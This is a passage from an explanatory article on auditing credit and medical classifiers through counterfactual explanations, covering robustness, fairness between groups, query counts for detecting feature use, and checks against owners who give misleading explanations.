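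Realism alone didn't make advice durable either. The nearest-neighbour method required changes almost as large as those from the balanced version of RobX, yet 17% of its advice failed. The strict version of RobX required changes 43% larger than the balanced one, with no visible benefit on this dataset. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user choose the compromise between small changes and durable advice by setting the minimum average probability of approval across several models. A higher minimum moves the counterfactual further past the boundary.

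The auditor can test findings about groups in the same way, by repeating the comparison on retrained copies of the model. If a gap in burden appears in only one of ten copies, it probably comes from chance in training. The gap still affects the people that model refuses, so the lender may need to replace the model even if its training method is sound.

### An unequal model or an unequal explainer

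Suppose an auditor compares the changes that a lender's explanations suggest to two groups. The model may require more effort from one group, or the explainer may be worse at finding small changes for that group. The lender may also have adjusted the explainer, but not the model, so that the suggested changes take equal effort for both groups. The table shows how these cases differ.

| Situation | True average distance, A and B | Average change in the explanations, A and B |
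|---|---|---|
| The model is unequal | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| The explainer is worse for group B | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| The lender adjusted the explainer | 1 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

The explanations look the same in the first two rows, although only the first reflects a difference in the model. The auditor can tell the cases apart by running a stronger search for shorter changes. The search will find them for group B if the explainer was worse for that group, and for group A if the lender lengthened that group's changes. If it finds none for either group, the gap probably comes from the model. The What-If method in Cavus and Yardimci's comparison may have worked better for one group than the other.

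In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) first trained each classifier to be fairer, so that the explanations wouldn't hide an unfair model, and then left it unchanged. A separate program learned by trial and error to recommend up to five changes that would work for similar shares of two groups. They also rewarded it for keeping the changes small.

Narrowing the gap between the sexes sometimes left both worse off. On data about Alzheimer's disease, one version of the program let each person choose the best change from the list, and 87% of one sex and 83% of the other could get a favourable prediction. Another version, which aimed to give both sexes the same number of widely effective changes, cut the gap from 4 points to 0.5 but lowered the shares to 61.6% and 61.1%. The recommended changes also involved scores for mental and daily functioning, which patients can't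 simply decide to raise.

The opposite problem is a model with equal outcomes but different rules for each group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose that people with the same relevant features should get the same explanation whatever their group. Suppose a lender scores group A with 3·income − 4·debt − 1 and group B with 4·income − 3·debt − 1. It approves an applicant with income 1 and debt 0 from either group, so comparing only these two decisions would miss that debt affects the score more in group A and income affects it more in group B.

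Popoola and Sheppard also warn that fair explanations don't prove that a model is fair, because its owner can make the explanations look fair when the model is not.

### What an auditor can learn from an explanation

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries an auditor needs to tell whether a model uses a particular feature. The owner keeps the model hidden and answers each query with a decision and an explanation. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of records that differ only in that feature, and about 300 pairs will usually be enough if 1% of all such pairs get different decisions.

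For a linear model, one truthful nearest counterfactual shows the relative weights of all the features, because the smallest change that alters the decision is parallel to the weights. In the loan model, the change (+0.6, −0.8) shows that the weights for income and debt are in the ratio 3 to −4. A change of zero for any feature would mean that the model ignores it.

The change ends at (0.6, 0.2), which lies on the boundary, so the auditor can also work out that the boundary must be 3·income − 4·debt = 1. The original applicant was refused, which tells the auditor which side of the boundary means refusal, so the auditor can now predict every decision the model will make. Only the scale of the score remains unknown, and that doesn't affect the decisions. An owner who wants to keep the model secret may object to revealing this much, and Yadav and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs as a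 possible solution.

The result depends on using straight-line distance and letting every feature vary continuously. If the auditor instead measures distance as the sum of absolute changes, the nearest counterfactual changes only debt, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model ignores income. A yes-or-no feature that the model uses may also stay the same if changing it adds too much distance.

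A nonlinear model is harder to check because the direction of its boundary varies. Suppose a lender penalises women only if their income is above 2. The counterfactual for a woman at (0, 1) ends at an income of 0.6, so an auditor couldn't detect the penalty from it. The auditor would need explanations from other parts of the data, and could never be sure of having covered them all without knowing the form of the model.

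Explanations can still reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. For a decision tree, the explanation is the series of tests that led to a decision. In the worst case, the auditor needs roughly as many queries as the tree has nodes, but the average is much lower. On a tree with 1,158 nodes trained on the Adult dataset, the auditor needed about 10 queries on average to discover that the model used gender, compared with 160 for random testing. On a credit tree with 1,030 nodes, the auditor needed an average of 54 queries with explanations and 905 with random testing.

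### When the explanation may be false

These savings require truthful answers. If the owner gives correct decisions but possibly false explanations, the auditor can easily check that a counterfactual changes the decision, but not that it is the nearest one that does. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling random points closer to the original than the counterfactual is. If one gets a different decision from the original, it becomes the new candidate, and the auditor samples again within the shorter distance.

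With many features, random sampling is an impractical way to find a smaller change than the one reported. Suppose the owner reports that the applicant at (0, 1) must cut her debt by 1.25, although a change of 1 would be enough. The model approves about 5% of the points within 1.25 units of her, so an auditor sampling those points at random would soon find an approved one. With 20 features, a straight boundary and the same two distances, the model approves only about 1 in 430,000. A directed search has a much better chance of finding the smaller change.

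Verifying an explanation can also take more queries than auditing the model without one. An anchor is an explanation that describes a region where the model gives nearly everyone the same decision. Checking the claimed share of people in the region who get that decision to within 1 percentage point takes about 18,400 queries at 95% confidence, by Yadav and colleagues' formula. Testing 300 random pairs might answer the auditor's question directly, and Yadav and colleagues recommend such tests when the model's owner is likely to lie.

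The auditor should query the model directly and generate explanations independently, using the owner's explanations as leads but not as evidence. The auditor also has to confirm that the answers come from the model in use, because analyzing the answers alone can't reveal whether the owner has substituted another model. One check is to resubmit past applications and compare the answers with the lender's actual decisions. As a stronger safeguard, Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold the model and answer the queries.

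### Whether explanations help people judge a model

A reliable explanation may still fail to help the person reading it. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) reports that people in an abstract task learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones. Choosing plausible counterfactuals for their stability may therefore make a model harder to understand. Günther and colleagues cite other research in which people found counterfactuals that covered a region easier to understand than those that covered a single point.

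Human reviewers can learn how a system behaves without recognising that it discriminates, so an auditor who relies on them should test separately whether they can recognise discrimination. The auditor could run a planted-fault test, randomly assigning reviewers to see either the decisions alone or the decisions with explanations.

The test should include unbiased models too, because explanations could simply make people more suspicious. Suppose half the models are biased, and reviewers who see explanations call 80% of the biased models and 70% of the unbiased ones unfair, compared with 60% and 30% for reviewers who don't see them. The explanations would help reviewers catch more biased models but lower their overall accuracy from 65% to 55%.

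### Repeat tests

| Test | Expected result | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Search again with new random starts and a second method | The same shortest distance and the same features | Keep the shortest distance and report all changes of about that size, especially any that involve a protected attribute |
| Alter the person's record slightly and search again | The distance changes by no more than the size of the alteration | Look for a shorter change, or for different limits on what may change |
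| Go 10% past the counterfactual, and let other features vary by realistic amounts | The decision stays changed | Don't present the change as dependable advice |
| Repeat the group comparison on retrained copies of the model | The gap has the same sign and a similar size | Report the gap as a property of one trained model |
| Run a stronger search for every group | Distances shrink by similar amounts | Correct the explainer's results before comparing groups |
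| Compare the owner's explanations with independent ones | Similar distances for each group | Rely on the independent results and ask the owner to explain the difference |
| Resubmit past applications | The same decisions as the lender issued | Find out which model is answering before continuing |
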